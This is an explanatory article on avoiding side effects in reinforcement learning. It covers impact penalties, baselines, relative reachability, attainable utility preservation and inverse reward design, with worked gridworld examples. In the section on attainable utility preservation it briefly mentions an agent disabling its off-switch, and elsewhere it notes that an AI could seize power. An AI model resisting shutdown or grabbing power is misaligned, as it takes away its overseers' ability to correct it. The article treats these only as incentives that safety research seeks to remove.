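# Avoiding side effects by inferring preferences from designed rewards and from the state of the world

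## The side-effect problem and the penalties first proposed for it

The side-effect problem is how to get an artificial agent to do a task without damaging things that the task description left out. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. Since 2016, researchers have mainly either penalized the agent for changing its surroundings or tried to have it infer what people would want it to leave alone.

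*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A breakable vase stands in the way. Alice forgot about the vase, so the reward function (the score that the robot maximises) has no term for it, and the robot walks straight through the vase. The robot found the best plan for the score it had, so nothing malfunctioned. A side effect, in this sense, is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not call for. It is negative when people mind it.

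The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (descriptions of how things stand), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function. At each time step the agent observes the state, takes an action, lands in a new state and collects a reward, and its aim is to make the rewards add up to as much as possible. Shah and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state, such as the number of broken vases:

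R(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + wₙ·fₙ(s)

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 for each step. The route through the vase takes four steps and the route around it takes six, so the totals are 6 and 4, and the robot breaks the vase. It may well have a feature that counts broken vases, but if that feature has a weight of zero, breaking the vase doesn't change the score, and any advantage, here two steps, is enough to decide the route. If Alice had subtracted 5 points for a broken vase, the totals would have been 1 and 4, and the robot would have gone around. The reward she wrote is a proxy reward. Her true reward, the score that would capture everything she wants, includes the vase, but the robot never sees it.

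Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built this gap into a set of small grid-based test worlds. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and the shortest route pushes the box irretrievably into a corner. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner. Across the suite, two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to do well on the visible score but did badly on the hidden one wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling a preference that its reward omits.

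### The 2016 statement and the frame problem

Later papers mostly take their statement of the problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who is worried about the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

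Amodei and colleagues thought the problem was worth tackling in general rather than task by task, because very different jobs can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the current state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, and disruptions move it away from that. A good deal of later work builds on this second observation. The paper suggested several remedies, including a penalty for change, a penalty learned over many tasks, and an agent that remains uncertain about its reward, and it acknowledged their weaknesses. For example, one idea was to limit the agent's "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how precisely it controls its future, but by that measure a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only a single bit.

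A footnote in the same paper links side effects to an older difficulty, the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs information about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, in McCarthy's abstract *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), moving a block normally doesn't change its colour, and painting a block doesn't move any block. Logic alone does not imply that these things stay the same, so someone has to write that down as "frame axioms". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. It would be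 better to have a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", by which a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changes.

The frame problem concerns describing what an action leaves unchanged, whereas the side-effect problem concerns what an agent *ought* to leave unchanged. But as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, both require someone to consider every aspect of the environment that should stay the same. For an agent with a task, these aspects are its frame conditions. An impact penalty can be read as a law of inertia for rewards, under which things should stay as they are unless the task's reward is large enough to justify changing them.

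### Charging the agent for change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s is from that baseline, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the distance counts. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already used the same subtraction for very powerful systems. They proposed tracking millions or billions of diverse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, reasoning that no AI could seize much power without disturbing some of them.

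The effect of a side-effect penalty depends heavily on the baseline, the state against which changes are measured. Using the agent's starting state, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for every change in the world, including changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the result with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish is travelling towards a hungry customer who will eat it, and an agent penalized for the dish's disappearance has a reason to take it off the belt. The inaction baseline, the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, removes that reason because the customer eats the sushi in that state too. Armstrong and Levinstein used a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on.

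Comparing outcomes with inaction can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is on the belt and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can reduce that penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back. To prevent this "offsetting", Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. This baseline can also remove the incentive for useful offsetting. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent leaves for the shops through a front door, and wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and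 closing the door again doesn't reduce the penalty. Doing nothing is also not always safe, or even well defined. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway, and Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that toy worlds usually have a do-nothing action while the real world does not.

The simplest distance measure is deviation from the starting features. The agent records the feature values f(s₀) at the start and subtracts λ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖, the size of the difference between those values and the current ones. If the two routes to the purple door differ only in the vase and λ is 3, the robot loses 3 points by breaking the vase and saves 2, so it goes around. Shah and colleagues compared their own method with this rule. Like other penalties that use the starting state as a baseline, the rule penalizes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It is also very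 sensitive to the choice of features. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how one represents it.

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, measures lost options. An earlier penalty applied whenever the agent could no longer return to the baseline state, but it was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states. The reachability of a state y from a state x is the expected value of γᴺ under the best plan for getting there, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The loss for each state is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the agent's current state, or zero if its reachability has increased. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps from the baseline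 has reachability 0.81. If the agent's actions put that state five steps away, its reachability drops to 0.59 and the loss is 0.22. If they make it permanently unreachable, the loss is the full 0.81. In the box world, pushing the box into a corner rules out every state in which the box stands elsewhere, so pushing it to the side incurs a smaller penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one the agent learns a Q-value, the total future reward it could collect under that function if it took a given action now and acted optimally afterwards. The penalty is

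Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

which the method then divides by a scaling term and multiplies by λ. The idea is that an action which leaves the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals untouched will probably leave its ability to pursue the right one untouched as well. The bars, for absolute value, mean that the agent pays for gains in ability as well as losses. This looks odd until one considers shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass. In five gridworlds the full method reached the best outcome every time, against three for relative reachability, and in the box world as few as five random auxiliary functions sufficed. The worlds were tiny, though, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well if it adopted their baseline and their absolute value.

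All of these methods leave the choice of λ to the designer. If λ is too low, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. They suggested that a designer could apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes effective. Lindner and colleagues are less confident, since the useful range can be so narrow that a designer lowering λ misses it and the agent goes straight from idle to unsafe. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

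A measure of how much has changed also fails to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and no value of λ fixes this. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, and others produce poison. The penalty favours whichever reaction releases the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. It would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost while it ran the plant, although most people would welcome that change. A high λ would shut the plant down, while a low one would risk releasing poison. The system lacks information about what people want, but researchers dispute whether an impact measure should use such information or be value-agnostic, that is, do without it.

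### Reading preferences from behaviour

One established way to get that information is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. It requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally, but then a single mistake by Alice would rule out her true reward.

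The common remedy is to treat her as Boltzmann-rational. She chooses better options with exponentially higher probability, so she makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rare. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward r picks option c as

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to her. The number β (beta) stands for how rational she is. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice.

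Alice's walk to the door shows how the inference works. With β at 1 and the earlier totals, if she minds about the vase, going around is worth 4 to her and going through it is worth 1, so she goes around with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), about 95 per cent. If she does not mind, going through is worth 6, and she goes around with a probability of only about 12 per cent. If an observer who thought the two cases equally likely sees her go around, the probability that she minds rises, by Bayes' rule, from 50 to about 89 per cent. With β at 0.1 it would rise only to 56 per cent, because an observer learns very little from the detour of someone who chooses almost at random.

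Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of a person who, on average, comes within some fixed margin of the best available reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference. It is more convenient than accurate, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that it is useful but argues that accurate inference about people's values needs a richer account of how they reason.

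Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using this kind of inference to recover the preferences that a designer leaves out of a reward function, instead of writing a penalty by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function she did write as evidence about what she wants. Shah and colleagues use the state of the world as evidence, arguing that people have already arranged it to suit themselves.

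## Treating a designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* opens with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot is then used in a place with lava, which she never considered. Its terrain detector was trained only on grass and dirt, so it classifies lava more or less at random. The reward for crossing lava is therefore arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into it. The conference summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a more ordinary example, in which a designer writes a driving reward with clean roads in mind, and the same reward can make the car go too fast on snowy roads.

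Both rewards worked well in the situations their designers had in mind, and inverse reward design (IRD) relies on this. An agent using IRD infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write the reward she did, given the environment she wrote it for. In a park without lava, a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it produce the same driving, so the fact that Alice wrote the one that ignores lava is no reason to think she doesn't mind the agent driving through it.

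In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that reward functions are a good way for people to communicate with an agent even if it doesn't take them literally. An agent that learns from a person's actions needs actions that would be the best choice under some set of preferences, and for many machines people can't easily produce any. For example, nobody can steer the motors of a robot arm with seven joints by hand. In practice people mark a series of points and a controller moves the arm between them, which in his view already amounts to giving the arm a reward that changes over time. A written reward always points to some sensible behaviour, namely whatever maximises it.

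### The reward design problem and its inverse

IRD reverses an older problem. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the choice of a reward function as an optimisation problem. They used "fitness" to mean a measure of how well an agent really does. Given a range of environments and a set of reward functions she could build into the agent, a designer looks for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

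A designer can benefit from giving a limited agent a reward that differs from her own fitness measure, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. For instance, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may never find a distant target unless it is also rewarded for getting closer. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues studied how to choose the reward for agents with limited computing power, which they called the "optimal reward problem".

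In that work the agent is limited, and the designer deliberately gives it a reward that differs from her own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer is limited, and that her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes and overlooks things. They then define the inverse problem with the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Does the agent know it? |
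|---|---|---|
| r* | the true reward | no, it has to infer this |
| R | the space of rewards that might be the true one | yes, with a prior probability for each |
| M̃ | the training environment: states, actions and their consequences, without a reward | yes |
| R̃ | the set of proxy rewards that the designer could have written | yes |
| π(ξ \| r̃, M̃) | the agent model: the probability that an agent with proxy r̃ takes path ξ in M̃ | yes |
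| r̃ | the proxy reward that she did write | yes |

The designer solves the forward problem, at least approximately. She knows r*, if only implicitly, and picks r̃ so that the resulting behaviour in M̃ earns a high true reward. The agent solves the inverse problem by inferring from r̃ a probability for each candidate in R. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), requires only that R have a prior and that there be a feasible way to approximate the posterior, the probabilities after the agent has taken the proxy into account.

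M̃ is generally not the environment the agent is now in, and for some products it is easy to identify. Hadfield-Menell described one such product to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. A company that makes household robots builds mock homes in a warehouse and hires roboticists, who adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there. The warehouse is the training environment, and the company can record it. In a looser sense, M̃ is whatever the designer pictured while writing the reward, and then somebody has to estimate it. Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that the model leaves out a potentially large piece of information, which is that designers tend to pick test environments that bring out what they care about.

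*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as a random variable that the agent cannot see, and treats the written reward as a proxy for it. However, it assumes that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. Under IRD, Alice fits the proxy to a known training environment. Without that connection, the agent could not tell which parts of the proxy Alice had reason to get right.

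### From the true reward to the proxy, and back

The central assumption is that the better a proxy reward makes the agent behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to have written it. This applies the Boltzmann-rational model of a noisy chooser to reward design. The options are the possible proxies, and the value of each one to the designer is the true reward of the behaviour it produces.

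Both rewards are again weighted sums of features. Let w* stand for the list of true weights and w̃ for the weights in the proxy. For a path ξ, let φ(ξ) be the list of feature totals along it, such as 4 cells of dirt and no cells of grass. The true reward of the path is then w*·φ(ξ), in which the dot means that one multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. The observation model is

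P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] )

The left side is the probability that Alice writes w̃ if her true weights are w* and she has M̃ in mind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the average over the paths that a robot with proxy w̃ would take in M̃, weighted by each path's probability under the agent model. β again measures how rational the chooser is, which here means how good a designer Alice is.

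The true weights are the same for every path, so they factor out of the average. If φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals, E[φ(ξ)], the exponent becomes β·(w*·φ̃). The proxy therefore enters the formula only through the behaviour it leads to in training, which φ̃ summarises.

To turn the proportion into a probability, one divides by the sum of the same expression over every proxy that Alice could have written. For a candidate w for the true weights, this normalising constant is

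Z̃(w) = ∫ exp( β · w·φ̃(v) ) dv

where v runs over the possible proxies and φ̃(v) is the average behaviour that proxy v produces. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of the evidence by the prior P(w), which gives the posterior

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [ exp( β · w·φ̃ ) / Z̃(w) ] · P(w)

A candidate gains probability if the behaviour that Alice chose is good by its standards compared with what her other options would have produced.

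### A map with dirt and grass

Suppose that the training map offers two routes to the target, one across 4 cells of dirt and the other across 2 cells of grass. Alice can choose between two proxies. One sends the robot over the dirt and the other sends it over the grass, and she picks the one that leads to dirt. Take β as 1 and let the robot always follow the best route for its proxy. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let it deviate a little, with better paths exponentially more probable.)

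If her true weights are −1 for a cell of dirt and −3 for a cell of grass, the dirt route is worth −4 to her and the grass route −6. She then picks the dirt proxy with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If both weights are −1, the dirt route is worth −4 but the grass route is worth −2, and the probability falls to 0.12. If an agent initially thought the two cases equally likely, then after seeing her pick the dirt proxy it assigns 88 per cent probability to the case in which she dislikes grass more than dirt.

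Adding lava as a third feature, with a true weight of either 0 or −10, gives four candidates, each with a prior probability of 0.25.

| Weights for dirt, grass, lava | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability of the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1, −3, −10 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1, −1, 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1, −1, −10 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

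Neither route crosses any lava, so the lava weight always multiplies zero. It drops out of the exponential and also out of the normalising constant. The probability that lava is bad was 0.5 before Alice wrote anything, and it is 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5 afterwards. The posterior on lava equals the prior. (This does require a prior in which the lava weight is independent of the others. If the agent assumed that people who dislike grass usually dislike lava too, then learning about grass would also shift its view of lava.)

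IRD leaves the robot uncertain whether lava is good or bad, which an agent that reads the proxy literally cannot represent. This uncertainty may not be enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior treats good and bad surprises as equally likely, the expected reward of lava is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which picks plans that do acceptably under the worst plausible reward.

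The proxy reward also leaves open how to weight features that always occur together in training. If a robot has two grass sensors that never disagree on the training map, a weight of −3 on one, −3 on the other, or −1.5 on each would produce identical driving. The robot therefore remains uncertain about what to do in a cell where the sensors disagree.

The agent can learn about lava from a training map that contains it. Suppose Alice also designs a reward for a second map, where the robot can cross either 3 cells of dirt or a single cell of lava, and she again picks a proxy that leads to dirt. The probability that she does this is more than 0.99 if lava has a weight of −10, but only about 0.05 if it has a weight of 0. The agent's confidence that lava is bad therefore rises from 50 to about 95 per cent.

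*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds a design method on this kind of combination. The designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, whereas she would normally have to find a single one that works in all of them. The method assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and on its own environment, so the agent can multiply the probabilities together:

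P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) · …

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Z̃(w) has two terms in the dirt-and-grass example, but in general it has infinitely many, one for each possible proxy, since a weight can be any number. Each term requires φ̃(v), the behaviour that proxy v would produce in the training environment, and finding φ̃(v) means solving a planning problem for v. Computing the sum is therefore about as much work as training a robot on every reward that Alice might have written.

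One also cannot leave out the constant Z̃(w). Programs usually explore a posterior by sampling. The Metropolis algorithm, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses, moves from one candidate to another with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posterior probabilities. An unknown constant cancels in this ratio if it is the same for all candidates, but Z̃(w) is different for each one. Statisticians call such a distribution "doubly intractable". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

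#### Sampling other proxies

One approximation replaces the infinite set with N randomly drawn proxies, w₀ to w_N₋₁. The program works out the feature totals φᵢ of the behaviour that each of them produces. It also works out φ_w, the totals one would get by optimising the candidate w itself. The estimate is then

Ẑ(w) = exp( β · w·φ_w ) + Σᵢ exp( β · w·φᵢ )

One version of the paper omits the exponential from the first term, printing it as w·φ_w. This must be a misprint, since another version and Hadfield-Menell's thesis both include the exponential, and omitting it would make the probability in the example negative. The weights there are −1 and −3, so w·φ_w is −4 and the exponentials are tiny, which would make the constant negative.

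Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the candidate's own term because they found that it helped in practice. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell suggests that it helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a fair approximation to the whole sum, and φ_w is by definition the behaviour that scores highest under w. Suppose that, on the dirt-and-grass map, the program draws only one proxy, which leads to dirt. Without the extra term, the grass route is missing from the sum, so Alice's choice looks equally probable under both sets of weights and the agent learns nothing. The extra term adds the short grass route to the sum for the candidate under which that route scores highest. The posterior for the candidate that penalizes grass then rises to 81 per cent, not far from the exact 88.

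The program can compute each φᵢ once and reuse it for every candidate. Each new candidate then requires solving only one more planning problem, to find φ_w. Hadfield-Menell considers this feasible in environments where inverse reinforcement learning already runs efficiently. For larger environments, he hoped to replace some of the computation with learning.

#### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

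The other approximation avoids proxies altogether and sums over the paths that the robot could take in the training environment:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp( w·φ(ξ) ) dξ )^β

With this constant, IRD becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In that method, a person with weights w demonstrates path ξ with probability exp(w·φ(ξ)) divided by the integral of the same expression over all paths. If she gives β independent demonstrations whose average feature totals are φ̃, the product of their probabilities is exp(β·w·φ̃) divided by the integral raised to the power β, which is the approximate IRD formula.

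The agent solves the training environment with the proxy reward that Alice wrote and records the resulting feature totals, φ̃. It then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with those totals. β is larger if the agent assumes that Alice is a better designer. Alice doesn't have to demonstrate anything, which matters if the robot is hard to steer.

On the dirt-and-grass map with β at 1, the approximation gives the same answer as the exact calculation, because there are two possible paths and exactly one proxy leads to each. At higher values of β the answers can differ. Suppose β is 5, and compare a grass weight of −3 with one of −10. In the exact model Alice makes one careful choice, and she almost certainly picks the dirt proxy under either weight, so her choice barely helps the agent tell the weights apart. In the approximation she makes five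 rather careless choices. A person with a grass weight of −3 takes the dirt route 88 per cent of the time, so the probability of taking it five times in a row is only 0.53, against nearly 1 for a person with a weight of −10. The agent therefore considers the stronger dislike almost twice as likely as the weaker one, although it has no more information about Alice than in the exact model.

The integral also covers every path the robot could physically take, including those that no available proxy would lead to. How much this matters presumably depends on the environment.

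### What a shift in the features leaves unchanged

The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Alice's program might start its dirt counter at 0 or at 10, and this choice should not affect what the robot infers about her. *Inverse Reward Design* proves (Proposition 1) that adding the same fixed list of numbers φ₀ to the feature totals of every path in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, both in the exact model and in the approximation that uses demonstrations.

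The shift adds the same amount to the reward of every path, so it doesn't change which paths a planner prefers, and φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀. This multiplies the numerator by exp(β·w·φ₀). Every term in Z̃(w) is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor comes out of the integral and cancels. In the other approximation, the integral is multiplied by exp(w·φ₀), and raising that to the power β gives the same factor, which also cancels.

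If the dirt counter starts at 10, the two routes have dirt totals of 14 and 10. Under weights of −1 and −3, they are worth −14 and −16 instead of −4 and −6. The difference is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88.

Without the cancellation, the agent would also make a cruder error. It would look only at exp(β·w·φ̃) and favour whichever weights gave Alice's chosen behaviour the highest absolute score. A candidate that gave 100 points for every cell would rate highly, even though under those weights Alice should have sent the robot on the longest walk available. With the cancellation, adding an equal amount to every path's reward doesn't make a candidate more likely, because the normalising constant rises by the same factor as the exponential.

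The proposition covers only shifts, not changes of unit, so the prior has to suit the units of the features. If the program measured dirt in half-cells and kept the same list of candidate weights, the dirt route would have a total of 8. A person with weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass would then prefer the grass route, which would score −6 against −8 for the dirt route.

The evidence determines only the differences in reward between paths, not the absolute level of any reward. Hadfield-Menell points out that each set of weights drawn from the posterior is interchangeable with a whole family of others that rank the paths identically but assign them different totals. This is harmless within a single reward function. It matters when a planner compares one plan's scores under several reward functions, as it must to find the worst case, because the comparison needs a common reference point.

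### Reading a reward as a listener reads a sentence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to the way people understand one another. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. They reason that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, so their interpretation depends on what else the speaker could have said. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of it.

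Later researchers turned this into a layered calculation. In a small example, either all the apples are red or only some of them are, with equal probability, and the speaker can say "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives each case a probability of one half, because "some" is literally true in both. The speaker anticipates this and chooses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would get her meaning. If all the apples are red, "all" always succeeds and "some" succeeds half the time, so she says "some" with probability one third. If only some are red, "some" is her only truthful option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" and reasons back through the speaker's choice therefore gives a probability of three quarters to the case where not all the apples are red.

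Alice, the reward designer, corresponds to the speaker, and her proxy reward corresponds to the speaker's words. The literal listener is a robot that maximises whatever reward it is given, and Alice chooses her proxy with such a robot in mind. An agent that uses IRD corresponds to the pragmatic listener. It infers why she chose this reward over the others, given what each would have made a literal robot do in the training environment.

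In both settings, how much a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Suppose Alice has ten possible proxies on the dirt-and-grass map. If nine lead to grass and she picks the one that leads to dirt, the probability that she dislikes grass rises from 50 to 97 per cent. If nine lead to dirt and she picks one of those, it rises only to 64 per cent, since even a fairly careless designer would probably have ended up with dirt. An agent that is wrong about which proxies Alice could have written will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from her choice, even if it knows her training environment perfectly.

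The analogy also explains the result for lava. A listener learns very little about pears from a remark about apples, just as an agent learns very little about lava from a reward written for a park without lava. Filan's interview with Hadfield-Menell includes a practical version of this idea, which is to interpret a goal that somebody gives you by considering the situations in which they expected you to act.

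IRD can miss information that a person would get from reading the reward. Suppose Alice did think of lava and gave it a weight of −10 in her proxy, but put no lava on the training map. Anyone reading her reward would assume she mentioned lava for a reason. But the observation model uses the proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, which is the same whatever weight she gives lava, so IRD's posterior on lava is still the prior. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a designer who realises her training environment lacks something important can add it there, which for Alice means putting lava on the map.

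## Acting under uncertainty about the reward: caution or questions

Inverse reward design (IRD) leaves the agent with a range of possible true rewards, and it still needs a rule for acting on them. Suppose Alice's robot reaches a new map with two routes to the target. A shortcut crosses one cell of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses six cells of dirt. The robot knows that each dirt cell has a weight of −1. Its training map had no lava, so it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

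| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −11 | −6 |
| 0 | −1 | −6 |
| +10 | +9 | −6 |
| Average | −1 | −6 |
| Worst case | −11 | −6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a set of possible rewards amounts to maximising their mean. A robot that does this behaves as if it were certain that lava has a weight of zero, so it drives through the lava and gains nothing from the inference. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour instead.

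A more pessimistic prior would also keep the first robot out of the lava. If the average lava weight were below −5, the shortcut would score less than −6 and the robot would go around. But whoever chose that prior must already have believed that unfamiliar things are usually bad.

The worst-case rule sends the robot around the unfamiliar cell whether it holds lava or gold. If it holds gold worth 10 points, the robot ends up with −6 instead of +9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, also using a pot of gold as their example. Over the three possible weights in the table, caution gains the robot 5 points in one case and loses it 5 and 15 in the others. That may be worthwhile if the bad outcome is irreversible, but the rule doesn't account for whether it is or for how probable the worst case is.

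### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and have the robot plan for the worst of them. The robot can look for the weights that are worst for a route as a whole, and choose the route ξ that maximises

minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Or it can look for the worst weights separately at every time step, which in a gridworld means for every cell s on the route, and maximise

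Σₛ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

The two rules can disagree when a route crosses more than one unfamiliar thing. Suppose the shortcut crosses one cell each of dirt, lava and ice, and the robot has drawn only two sets of weights. In one set, lava has a weight of −10 and ice +10, and in the other these are reversed. If the robot scores the route as a whole, the shortcut gets −1 under both sets, because lava and ice cancel out, so the robot takes it. If the robot uses the worst weight for each cell separately, lava and ice both count as −10. The shortcut then scores −21 and the robot takes the detour, even though the shortcut's total is only −1 under either set.

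Planning cell by cell is also easier to compute, because the minimum for each cell is an ordinary reward that any standard planner can maximise. The worst case for a whole route doesn't split into scores for single cells, so it needs a different method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming.

Before their main experiment, they compared the two rules and found planning cell by cell substantially more robust. They suspect it helped because their approximation of the posterior was crude. The whole-route rule works only if a single draw gives a low weight to every unfamiliar terrain, whereas the cell-by-cell rule needs a low weight for each terrain in at least one draw, which can be a different draw for each. If the weights of lava and ice are independent and each is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, five draws include one with both at −10 about 45 per cent of the time.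 They include a −10 for each terrain, not necessarily in the same draw, about 75 per cent of the time.

Either rule also needs a reference point. Shifting the features of every route by the same amount doesn't affect a robot that maximises an average, but it can reverse the choice of a cautious one. Suppose Alice's program starts both its dirt counter and its lava counter at −1. The shortcut then has totals of zero, so it scores 0 whatever the weight on lava. The detour has totals of 5 for dirt and −1 for lava, so it scores −15 if the weight on lava is +10. To avoid that score, the cautious robot drives through the lava. In general, an option whose totals all happen to be zero wins unless some other option beats it under every set of weights.

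Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** It scores zero under every set of weights, so a robot that is very unsure about everything else tries to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** The robot measures each route against the average feature totals that the proxy produced in training. A route with the same totals scores zero under every set of weights, so the robot falls back on doing what it did in training.
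- **The other routes.** For each set of weights, the program adds up exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all routes and subtracts the logarithm of the sum. A route's score is then the logarithm of the probability that a noisy chooser with those weights would take it. The robot looks for a route that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every set.

The choice of reference point matters on the map with the shortcut and the detour. The following scores hold if the robot starts on dirt, crossed four cells of dirt in training, and has only these two routes.

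| Reference point | Shortcut, worst case | Detour, worst case | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters that start at zero | −11 | −6 | the detour |
| Starting state | −9 | 0 | the detour |
| Training behaviour | −7 | −2 | the detour |
| Other routes | −5 | −15 | the shortcut |

If the robot judges each route by how much worse it could turn out than the others, it takes the shortcut into the lava. The shortcut is 5 points worse than the detour if the unfamiliar cell is bad, but the detour is 15 points worse than the shortcut if the cell is good, because the robot misses the gold.

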